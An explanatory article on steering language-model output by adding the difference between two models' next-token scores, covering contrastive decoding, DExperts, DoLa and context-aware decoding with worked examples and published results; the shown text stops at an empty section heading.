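# Steering text generation with the difference between two models' predictions

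## Next-token predictions and the basic subtraction

A language model writes text by predicting one small piece, called a token, at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a separate rule uses those scores to choose one. Anyone with access to the scores can change them before the choice is made, which alters the text without retraining the model. One family of methods runs two models on the same text (or one model under two conditions), subtracts one set of scores from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference to the scores used to choose the next token.

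Subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels out whatever the two models share. If they differ only in that one of them went through safety training, the difference is roughly what that training did to this particular prediction. Adding more of the difference to the trained model's scores exaggerates the effect of the training, subtracting it undoes some of the effect, and adding it to the scores of a third model that never had the training transfers the effect to that model. Researchers have used this method to make text less toxic and less repetitive, to customise models whose internals they cannot access, and more recently to look for bad behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

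### From scores to text

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly line up with words; in a German title that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, break down, 12 words take 27 tokens. The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. For each of them the model computes a logit, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

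probability of token i = exp(logit of i) ÷ sum of exp(logit of k) over every token k

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the text "So long and thanks for" and a pretend vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. Both methods add the chosen token to the text, and the model then scores the whole vocabulary again with the longer text as its context. Greedy decoding tends to give generic, repetitive prose. Plain sampling picks odd tokens fairly often, because each one is very unlikely but there are so many that their probabilities add up. A common compromise is to divide all the logits by a number called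 the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and the probabilities of the weaker candidates fall.

A base model has only learned to predict text, usually from an enormous scrape of the web. It continues a prompt and does not necessarily answer it. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Finetuning is further training that changes this behaviour. It includes instruction tuning (training on instructions paired with good responses), reinforcement learning (rewarding preferred or verifiably correct responses) and safety training.

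A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is zero for a token that is certain and more negative for less likely tokens. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is calculated by subtracting each token's log-probability under the second distribution from its log-probability under the first, then averaging these differences, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value.

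### Why logits and log-probabilities are interchangeable

Some methods subtract logits and others subtract log-probabilities. This looks like a substantive choice, but both give the same final distribution. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log-probability of token i = logit of i − c

where c is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. The value of c depends on the model and the context, but it is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Swapping logits for log-probabilities therefore moves every token's combined score by one shared amount, and the softmax ignores shared amounts. Adding 10 to all four logits in the example above multiplies every exponential by the same factor, in the numerator and the denominator alike, and the factor cancels.

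This is useful because companies that sell access to a model typically return log-probabilities but not logits. The raw logits can't be recovered from the log-probabilities, but *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability gives exactly the same result as subtracting the average logit from each logit.

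Adding the same constant to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that no other change to the logits does. So a single raw logit difference means very little, and the information is in how the difference varies from token to token. For example, a token whose logit is 3 points higher in the finetuned model has become less likely if every other token's logit is 5 points higher.

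### The common formula

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, a method for steering a model away from toxic text, wrote the operation in a form that covers most of what came later. It uses three predictions for the same context. The target is the model whose output needs changing, the expert is the model whose scores the method adds, and the anti-expert is the model whose scores it subtracts:

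new scores = target scores + α × (expert scores − anti-expert scores)

A softmax turns the new scores into probabilities, the chosen token is added to the end of the text for all three models, and the process repeats. The multiplier α sets the strength of the steering, and α = 0 leaves the target unchanged. A negative α swaps the roles of the expert and anti-expert. Liu and colleagues used the same expert and anti-expert to steer text toward positive sentiment with α = 3.2 and toward negative sentiment with α = −3.2.

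Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the same rule has a second form:

new probability of token i ∝ target probability of i × (expert probability of i ÷ anti-expert probability of i)^α

The sign ∝ means that the results still need to be divided by their total so that they sum to one. The two forms are the same calculation, but the second is easier to reason with. A token that is twice as probable under the expert as under the anti-expert gets a factor of 2 at α = 1 and a factor of 4 at α = 2. A token with the same probability under both gets a factor of 1.

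The subtraction only makes sense if all the models score the same list of tokens, called a vocabulary. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) state that this is the only compatibility requirement and that the models can differ in size and come from different families. The method uses only the target model's scores, so it doesn't require access to the model's internal weights. It does require more computation, since each token now takes up to three model runs.

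Often two models are enough, because the target can double as the expert. The formula then becomes

new scores = (1 + α) × expert scores − α × anti-expert scores

*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) uses this version and notes that it is the DExperts formula with one model in two roles. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) gives it in the same form. The two weights sum to one, so if the models agree completely, the result is the expert's own distribution. The original *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) used only the expert's log-probability minus the anti-expert's, and applied this score only to tokens that the expert rated as reasonably likely. That amounts to letting α grow without limit among those tokens.

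The notation in these papers is easy to misread. The two later papers write β for the strength. All three use α for a separate quantity, the plausibility threshold τ, which is the fraction of the top token's probability that a token must reach to pass the filter.

### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has just three tokens, A, B and C, and the three models give them these probabilities:

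| Token | Target | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

At α = 1, multiplying each target probability by its ratio gives 0.24, 0.45 and 0.20. These sum to 0.89, and dividing by 0.89 gives the results in the table. At α = 2, the ratios are squared before multiplying, which gives 0.096, 0.675 and 0.400, for a total of 1.171.

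Logarithms give the same result. Token A's log-probability is −0.51 under the target, −1.61 under the expert and −0.69 under the anti-expert. Subtracting the anti-expert's value from the expert's gives −0.92. At α = 1, adding this to the target's −0.51 gives a new score of −1.43, and the exponential of −1.43 is 0.24.

Greedy decoding picks A from the target's distribution and B from either result. At α = 2, the probability of C rises from 0.1 to 0.34, which is higher than any of the three models gave it. C was not the expert's most probable token, but the expert gave it twice the probability that the anti-expert did, and the formula raises a token's probability according to that ratio. When α exceeds about 3.8, C becomes the most probable token. A ratio of 2 can also come from two tiny probabilities, which is why large values of α are risky and why many of these methods filter out implausible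 tokens.

KL divergence measures how far the result is from the target's original distribution. It is 0.23 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) at α = 1 and 0.63 nats at α = 2, so doubling the strength nearly tripled the divergence.

The subtraction uses logarithms because subtracting the probabilities themselves can produce negative probabilities. In this example, plain subtraction gives usable values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 at α = 1, but at α = 3 it gives token A a probability of −0.3. Plain subtraction also treats a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 as equal to a rise from 0.500 to 0.510, although the first makes a token eleven times as likely and the second barely changes its probability. With logarithms, the first rise counts as a much larger change.

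### What can differ between the two predictions

The formula is indifferent to where the expert and anti-expert come from, and most of the variety among methods lies in that choice.

| What differs | Added prediction | Subtracted prediction | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Larger model | Smaller model | Contrastive decoding |
| Finetuning | Finetuned model | Its earlier version, or a model finetuned on opposite data | DExperts, proxy-tuning, logit diff amplification |
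| Prompt | Model with an instruction, document or worked examples | Same model with less or different context | Context-aware decoding, classifier-free guidance |
| Layer | Model's final layer | An earlier layer of the same model | DoLa |

A typical pair for the size contrast, according to *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022), is GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 Small, the largest and smallest versions of an early OpenAI model. The prompt contrast needs only one model. *Chain-of-Thought Augmentation with Logit Contrast for Enhanced Reasoning in Language Models* (2024) runs the same model twice, once with eight worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and once with a poorer "amateur" prompt. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and the layer contrast uses a provisional prediction read off before the last one. Model arithmetic, a more general scheme, combines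 several models and prompts in one sum.

The difference between two models' predictions isolates a property more cleanly when the models are otherwise well matched. For detoxification, Liu, Sap and colleagues subtracted the predictions of a model finetuned on toxic internet comments from those of an expert finetuned on non-toxic comments from the same collection. Both models pick up the general style of internet comments, which largely cancels, so more of the difference concerns toxicity than if the toxic model were subtracted alone.

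The rows of the table also overlap. Proxy-tuning takes the scores of a large base model, adds those of a small finetuned model and subtracts those of a small base model. At α = 1, as Liu and colleagues observe, this is the same as adding the difference between the large and small base models' scores to those of the small finetuned model. The method can therefore be seen as either transferring finetuning to a larger model or giving a small finetuned model the benefit of size.

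### Products of experts

Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, trace contrastive decoding, DExperts, classifier-free guidance and context-aware decoding to the product of experts. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, described this method as a way to combine several simple models of the same data. It multiplies the probabilities that the models assign to each possibility, then rescales the products so that they sum to one.

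Hinton contrasted this with a mixture, which takes a weighted average. Averaging the target and expert from the example gives token C a probability of 0.15, midway between the models' 0.1 and 0.2. Multiplying them and renormalizing gives C about 0.06, lower than either model did, because both gave it a fairly low probability. A product can thus be sharper than any of its components, since any one expert can rule out an option by giving it a very low probability. In Hinton's illustration for sentences, one expert could enforce agreement of tenses, another agreement in number, and a third the usual order of size and colour adjectives.

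Subtracting an anti-expert's scores means dividing by its probabilities, and the result is still a product of experts. Hinton noted that a factor need not be a probability as long as it is positive, and one divided by the anti-expert's probability is always positive because a softmax never outputs exactly zero.

Hinton also warned that it is hard to sample from a product of experts. For whole sentences, rescaling would require a sum over every possible sentence. The decoding methods instead multiply and rescale one token at a time, so the sum runs only over the vocabulary and a single softmax does the rescaling. Because the rescaling total (0.89 in the example at α = 1) varies with context, the generated text follows a somewhat different distribution from the one obtained by multiplying the models' probabilities for complete texts and rescaling once.

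## Contrasting a strong model with a weak one

Model size is the easiest difference to use, because developers often release the same model in several sizes, so nobody has to train an expert or an anti-expert. Li, Holtzman and colleagues based *Contrastive Decoding* on the observation that large and small language models both repeat themselves, drift off topic and contradict earlier text, but small ones do so more often. When a repeated phrase is the most probable continuation under both models, the large one usually gives the alternatives more probability than the small one does. Subtracting the small model's log-probabilities from the large one's therefore lowers the repetition's score relative to the alternatives, so an alternative can be chosen instead. The large model is called the expert, and the small one, which replaces the anti-expert, is called the amateur.

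### One step of the method

1. The expert and the amateur each assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. In the main experiments the expert received the whole prompt, while the amateur received only the prompt's last token and the continuation so far, which made it worse at staying on topic.
2. The plausibility threshold τ, which the paper sets to 0.1, filters the tokens. If the expert's top token has a probability of 0.4, the others need at least 0.04 under the expert to stay eligible.
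3. Each remaining token gets a score: its log-probability under the expert minus its log-probability under the amateur.
4. Beam search chooses the text. It keeps the five partial continuations with the highest total scores, extends each of them by a token, and again keeps the best five.

In the paper's running example, the expert gives high probability to repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text has already mentioned. The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1, but it gets a much better score than the repetitions because the amateur gives it a much lower probability than the expert does.

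Lowering the amateur's temperature makes the subtraction penalise the amateur's most probable tokens more. A very high temperature makes the amateur's distribution almost uniform, so the subtraction leaves the expert's ranking as it was, and the repetition comes back.

### Why the subtraction needs a threshold

The score in step 3 depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, however small they are. In the same example, the expert gives the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are tiny, but the expert's is nearly 40,000 times the amateur's, and the logarithm of that ratio, 10.6, is the highest score of any token. A token with a probability of 0.5 under the expert and 0.05 under the amateur would score only 2.3.

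Obvious tokens have the opposite problem. The models' tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006. When the amateur's probability is 0.99, the score can't exceed 0.01 even if the expert's probability is 1. Any wrong token that is a few percent more likely under the expert than under the amateur will score higher.

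The threshold fixes both cases. "NetMessage" falls far below the cut-off, and after "unic" no other token reaches a tenth of 0.99, so "orn" is the only candidate left. With τ = 0.1, only one candidate remains whenever the expert's top token has a probability above about 0.91, and the amateur then has no influence on the choice.

When Li, Holtzman and colleagues removed the threshold, the generated text became incoherent. Its score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human-written ones (1 is best), dropped from 0.92 to 0.01. The diversity score, which falls when word sequences recur, rose to the maximum of 1.0, presumably because near-random tokens rarely repeat.

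The threshold is too coarse when the expert is unsure. The method then ranks every token above the cut-off by the ratio alone, so it can still choose one with a tenth of the top token's probability.

### Automatic scores and human readers

The original experiments paired GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with GPT-2 Small, and two sizes of Meta's OPT model (6.7 and 13 billion parameters) with the 125-million-parameter version. The models generated 256-token continuations from the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories. On Wikipedia text with OPT-13B, greedy decoding was so repetitive that its MAUVE score was 0.08. Nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, scored 0.89, and contrastive decoding scored 0.91. The two methods differed more in coherence, measured as the similarity between numerical representations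 of the prompt and the continuation. Contrastive decoding scored 0.69 and nucleus sampling scored 0.55.

Crowdworkers who compared pairs of continuations for coherence preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, on average. For fluency the ratio was only 1.4, and they preferred nucleus sampling for GPT-2 XL's stories, by 49% to 40%.

A larger gap in size between the models gave better text, up to a point. Replacing the amateur with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, lowered MAUVE to 0.73. A trigram model makes many mistakes, but not the ones the expert tends to make. For summarisation, using a small summarisation model as the amateur gave worse results than using no amateur. The most probable summaries are already good, so there is less to gain from steering away from them.

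Within weeks, Yixuan Su and Jialu Xu compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*. Contrastive search uses only one model. It takes the model's five or six most probable tokens and weighs each one's probability against a penalty for resembling any earlier token, as measured by the model's internal representations. Four native speakers judged which of two continuations a human was more likely to have written.

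| GPT-2 XL text | MAUVE: contrastive decoding | MAUVE: contrastive search | Judges preferred contrastive decoding | Judges preferred contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92.2 | 84.1 | 29.5% | 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | 91.5 | 78.0 | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| Stories | 93.2 | 84.7 | 32.0% | 67.0% |

The judges' ranking was the reverse of MAUVE's in all three domains. Part of the reason may be that both papers' MAUVE scores cover only short extracts. Su and Xu followed the earlier practice of cutting each text to its first 128 tokens, half the maximum length, so the scores don't reflect repetition that starts later. Their sample of contrastive decoding, a news story about drone strikes, repeats "The Pentagon" and "The drones would likely" as it goes on.

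The coherence scores don't establish which method is better, because the two papers define coherence differently. Su and Xu used the average log-probability of the continuation under another language model, and contrastive search scores higher on that measure. But greedy decoding, which produces the most repetitive text of all, scores higher still, so the measure rewards predictability. Su had co-invented contrastive search, and each paper found its own authors' method better. The human preference is large enough to take seriously, though it comes from four people and 150 prompts.

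### Gains and losses on reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis applied the contrast to questions with checkable answers in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They kept the threshold at 0.1 but used the version of the formula with an adjustable strength, usually α = 0.5. The expert was LLaMA-65B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, and the amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. For the maths problems, the prompt contained eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

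| Task | LLaMA-65B alone | With contrast, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| ASDiv (maths problems) | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| SVAMP (maths problems) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.5 | 63.4 |
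| OpenBookQA (factual recall) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.2 | 69.9 |

Contrastive decoding produces real gains, but only in some settings. It gave no consistent benefit on GSM8K when the prompts left out worked reasoning, and it made pure arithmetic slightly worse. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the contrast can only amplify what the expert has learned better than the amateur, which would explain why it didn't improve results on MATH, where the expert solved about a tenth of the problems. They also read the answers to 100 GSM8K problems and found that contrastive decoding led to fewer missing steps (20 errors against 22) and fewer misunderstandings of the question (21 against 24), but more arithmetic errors (8 against 4). Differences of two or three problems are weak evidence about why the method helps. There is stronger evidence, from 26,000 sampled solutions, that it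 reduced copying from the question.

The choice of amateur could turn a gain into a loss. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the GSM8K score to 49.9, while a checkpoint of the same model from a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0. Whether the amateur still lacks the skill in question therefore matters more than its size.

The GSM8K score also depended on the strength of the contrast, α. It was highest at α = 0.25, reaching 57.7, and fell to 44.6 at α = 1, well below the score of the expert alone.

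### Extrapolating to a larger model

In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that subtracting a weak model's predictions from a strong model's improves the result because it estimates what a much larger model would predict. Suppose a token's logit is 2 under a small model and 3 under a model ten times as large. If the trend continues, a model ten times larger again would give it 4. Contrastive decoding extrapolates this way for every token at once.

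Their theorem assumes that each token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. The contrastive score adds α times the logit difference to the expert's logit, so it lies on the same line, beyond the expert by α times the distance between the two models. In terms of size, that point is

hypothetical size = expert size × (expert size ÷ amateur size)^α

LLaMA-65B is about 43 times the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter amateur. The hypothetical model has roughly 430 billion parameters at α = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at α = 1.

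This explains several of the earlier findings. A wider gap between the models gives a longer baseline for the extrapolation. The models should come from the same family, because otherwise the extrapolation also reflects differences in their training data. If the amateur's data mentioned one politician more often than the expert's, the contrast would push the text towards a rival.

The straight line is only an approximation, and it fails on GSM8K at α = 1. The score there was lower than the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA's, though a real 2.8-trillion-parameter LLaMA would hardly do worse. The theorem also doesn't cover the original method. Chang and colleagues express the strength as an amateur temperature T, with α = 1/(T − 1), and require T to be above 1, but the original experiments used 0.5 and 1.0.

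The account predicts a specific failure, which Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, a question's clues clearly point to bees. Both models give "Bees" a high probability, but only the expert also gives some to "Invertebrates", a vaguer and less accurate answer. To use invented numbers, suppose "Bees" has a probability of 0.5 under both models, while "Invertebrates" has 0.1 under the expert and 0.005 under the amateur. At α = 1 the contrast leaves the weight of "Bees" at 0.5 and multiplies that of "Invertebrates" by 20, to 2.0, so the wrong answer ranks first. A threshold of 0.1 doesn't exclude it, because the expert's probability for "Invertebrates" is more than a tenth of its probability for "Bees". The losses on factual recall may have the same cause, since a small model already knows many common facts.

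To fix this, Chang and colleagues replaced the line with a curve that levels off. Their method, asymptotic probability decoding, uses the probabilities from a whole family of models to estimate the value each token's probability would approach as model size grows to infinity. It then finetunes the amateur so that the usual subtraction gives roughly that value. Generation takes no more computation than before.

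They tested the curved version on Pythia, a family of open models, with a 6.9-billion-parameter expert and a 70-million-parameter amateur. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the correct answer is more probable. On science questions from the QASC dataset, ordinary contrastive decoding and the curved version did about equally well (7.74 and 7.77, against 8.13 for the expert alone). Adding the relevant facts to the prompt made the questions easier. Ordinary contrastive decoding then barely improved on the expert (5.69 against 5.70), while the curved version reached 5.02. We would expect this result if the straight line fails on easy answers.

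### Using a model's own early layers as the amateur

A second model takes up memory, and one of a suitable size may not exist. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead takes the amateur's predictions from an earlier layer of the expert. A model's last step converts the output of its final layer into logits, and applying the same conversion to an earlier layer's output gives a provisional prediction. For each new token, DoLa compares the final prediction with those of a set of candidate layers and picks the layer whose prediction differs most, as measured by a symmetric relative of KL divergence. It then subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the final ones, subject to the usual threshold of 0.1.

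DoLa relies on the claim that factual knowledge emerges in a model's later layers. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model might give "Seattle" a steady probability in all its layers, because it is a plausible kind of word, while "Olympia" gains probability only in the later ones. Subtracting an earlier layer's predictions from the final layer's should therefore favour "Olympia". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised LLaMA-65B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 34.8 to 49.2, and generation took only 1% to 8% longer. Contrastive decoding with LLaMA-7B as the amateur scored 43.4 and answered "I have no comment" to 45% of the questions.

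In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested DoLa on ten models from seven families, and most of the improvement disappeared. They also found a scoring error in the original multiple-choice results. Chuang and colleagues had summed the contrast scores of an answer's tokens as if they were log-probabilities, without first applying a softmax. This error can favour an answer merely because of its length. The table gives the corrected share of probability assigned to true answers on TruthfulQA.

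| Model | Ordinary prediction | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 (originally 0.64) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Even Pythia's gain didn't carry over to a second factuality test, where its accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. Da Silva and colleagues found that, in the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stay low and then rise sharply at the same layer. The false answer doesn't become likely before the true one does, so an early layer's predictions are of little help in telling them apart.

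*PruneCD* (2025) points to a related problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The early predictions that DoLa selected had an average entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread) of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. If those figures are in nats, the early predictions were almost uniform, since the maximum for Llama 3's vocabulary size is 11.76. Subtracting a uniform distribution changes nothing, which would also explain the identical scores in several rows of the table. *PruneCD* instead proposes using a copy of the model with some layers removed as the amateur, so that its predictions are worse but still informative.

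Tuning has not fixed the layer contrast either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried 24 settings on Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and none produced a meaningful net gain. The test used 200 questions that the model had confidently got wrong and 200 that it had confidently got right. In one setting for Mistral, the contrast corrected 7 of the wrong answers but made 23 of the right ones wrong. Confident errors are a hard test for any decoding method, but they are the errors a factuality method most needs to fix.

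### Contrasting predictions with and without a document

The other single-model variant changes the input. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) wanted models to rely on a supplied document when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Given a text that listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered that the country had won two. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model once with the document and once without it, then uses the two sets of scores as the expert and anti-expert in the two-model formula. This further boosts tokens that the document makes more likely, but not those the model would have predicted anyway. Image generators use the same formula under the name classifier-free guidance.

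The largest gains came on questions where the experimenters had replaced the correct answer in the document with a random name of the same kind. LLaMA-30B gave the answer in the document 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding at α = 1. With the original documents, that share rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. In summaries of news articles, at α = 0.5, the score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

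FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, gained much less. Its 11-billion-parameter version already followed the altered documents 73.0% of the time, and the contrast raised this to 77.1%. On the unaltered documents, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model having seen this dataset during instruction tuning. Still, current assistants resemble FLAN-T5 more than the LLaMA base model, so its smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much the method would help them.

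A high score on the altered documents also means that the model repeated false claims because they were in the documents. That is the right behaviour only if the document is more reliable than the model's memory. Later work tries to adjust the balance between the two case by case. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), a recent variant, cites one method that adapts to conflicts between the document and the model's own knowledge, and another, by Tao and Agrawal, that aims to do no worse than ordinary decoding.

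### Whether the gains persist

For DoLa, the answer is mostly no. For the original contrast between a large and a small model, there is little evidence on current text models, and most of the recent critical work concerns models that take images as well as text.

In vision-language models, the amateur is usually the same model with a spoiled input, such as a blurred image. The aim is to stop the model from describing objects that aren't there. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that the plausibility threshold accounted for nearly all of the apparent improvement. The threshold removes unlikely tokens, so sampling behaves more like greedy decoding, which makes fewer such mistakes with or without a contrast. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about image captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in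 MLLMs*. When they replaced the logit differences with random noise of similar size, the results stayed the same or improved. The logit differences raised the scores of imaginary objects about as often as they lowered them.

This criticism doesn't directly apply to the reasoning results. O'Brien and Lewis used greedy decoding on both sides of their comparison, and the expert's top token always passes the threshold, so the threshold alone could not have changed any answer. In another experiment, which took the majority answer from many sampled solutions, they found that the threshold alone gave no benefit, while the full contrast raised the GSM8K score from 68.0 to 74.0 with 20 samples. The image studies do show that tests of a contrast with sampling need a control that applies the threshold without the subtraction.

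Another worry is that small models have become too good to serve as amateurs. LLaMA-7B solved only about 11% of GSM8K problems, yet it was already too strong an amateur for LLaMA-65B, and today's small models do far better. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' log-probabilities in pairs from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. For 81% of the tokens that contrastive decoding ranked first, the two log-probabilities differed by less than 1, so neither model made the token more than 2.7 times as likely as the other did. At α = 0.5, a difference of that size multiplies a token's weight by at most 1.65. This limits the contrast's effect at most positions, but it doesn't prove the contrast useless, because a few decisive tokens can still change the answer to a maths problem.

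The amateur also adds more overhead than it used to. O'Brien and Lewis estimated that their small amateur added about 3% to the computation. In the newer Qwen3 pair, the amateur has about a fifth of the expert's parameters but took three-quarters as long per token. Liu, Dong and colleagues recovered much of the lost time by having a small, fast model draft several tokens, which the expert and amateur then check together. This made generation 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding without changing the distribution of its output. Their accuracy tests checked that the faster version matches the slower one, not whether the contrast still improves on a good expert.

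Some researchers now do the extra computation only once, during training. *LightReasoner* (2025) turns the differences between expert and amateur into a training signal, so the finished model runs alone. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses the contrast to write training examples. Its expert is a finetuned model and its amateur is the same model before finetuning, so the subtraction isolates the ability to follow instructions.

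## Adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

Subtracting a small model's predictions from a large model's only strengthens qualities that improve with model size. Steering text by some other property, such as toxicity or mood, requires two models that differ in that property, and someone usually has to train them. For DExperts, Liu and colleagues finetuned the expert on text with the property they wanted and the anti-expert on text with the opposite property.

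### Making text less toxic

The target model was GPT-2 Large. The expert and anti-expert were trained on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The anti-expert's training set was about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had marked as toxic, and the expert's was 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic.

At each step, the target model alone determined the eligible tokens, which were the smallest set that held 90% of its probability. The logit difference, multiplied by α = 2, then changed the probabilities within that set. Restricting the tokens this way serves the same purpose as the plausibility threshold in contrastive decoding.

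Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word could be "her", which steers the sentence towards violence even though no list of banned words would include it. The toxic model gives "her" more weight than "his", so subtracting its predictions makes "her" less likely.

For the main test, they generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They measured fluency as perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, where lower is better.

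| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large trained further on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi (an earlier method that estimates how toxic each next token would make the text) | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| Target and anti-expert, no expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Target, expert and anti-expert (GPT-2 Small) | 11.8% | 38.2 |
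| Target, expert and anti-expert (GPT-2 Large) | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The second row shows why an anti-expert helps. Finetuning on 1.4 million non-toxic comments barely reduced toxicity, presumably because the model mostly learned how comments in general are written. Comparing it with a model trained on toxic comments of the same kind helps isolate the difference in toxicity, which α can then amplify beyond anything in the expert's own predictions.

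The anti-expert also takes little data and time to train. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of finetuning on one GPU were enough to match GeDi. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which Liu and colleagues could access only through an API that returned the 100 most probable tokens. There, it reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Human raters saw a much smaller improvement. They judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. The two results are compatible because the raters compared single continuations, so most of their pairs probably contained nothing toxic. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, a 52% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean a chance of only about 3% for each.

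### When an anti-expert is enough

If the expert is left out, the target model takes its place, as in the two-model formula. This version still reduced toxicity more than every earlier method tested, and it needed no examples of non-toxic text. But perplexity rose to 52.0 and the text became less varied, probably because there was no expert to cancel out the anti-expert's internet-comment style.

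Steering sentiment was harder. Liu and colleagues trained a positive and a negative model on about 4,000 film reviews each and used them to steer GPT-2 Large towards positive text. They tested neutral prompts, which GPT-2 without steering had continued positively about half the time, and negative prompts, which it had continued negatively in all 25 attempts.

| Method | Positive continuations, neutral prompts | Positive continuations, negative prompts | Perplexity |
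|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Target and negative anti-expert, α = 2 | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| Target, expert and anti-expert, α = 3.2 | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

An anti-expert alone works when almost anything else would be acceptable. Most ordinary text is non-toxic, so steering away from toxic text usually produces something harmless. But text that isn't negative may be neutral or merely strange, so steering towards positive text requires the expert. The positive expert by itself did best on negative prompts, but it tended to produce film reviews whatever the subject.

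A toxic model can also help edit existing text. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) describes a method that compares the predictions of a toxic and a non-toxic model for each token in a sentence, masks the tokens on which they disagree most, and fills the gaps using the same kind of steering.

### Harmless text that the subtraction suppresses

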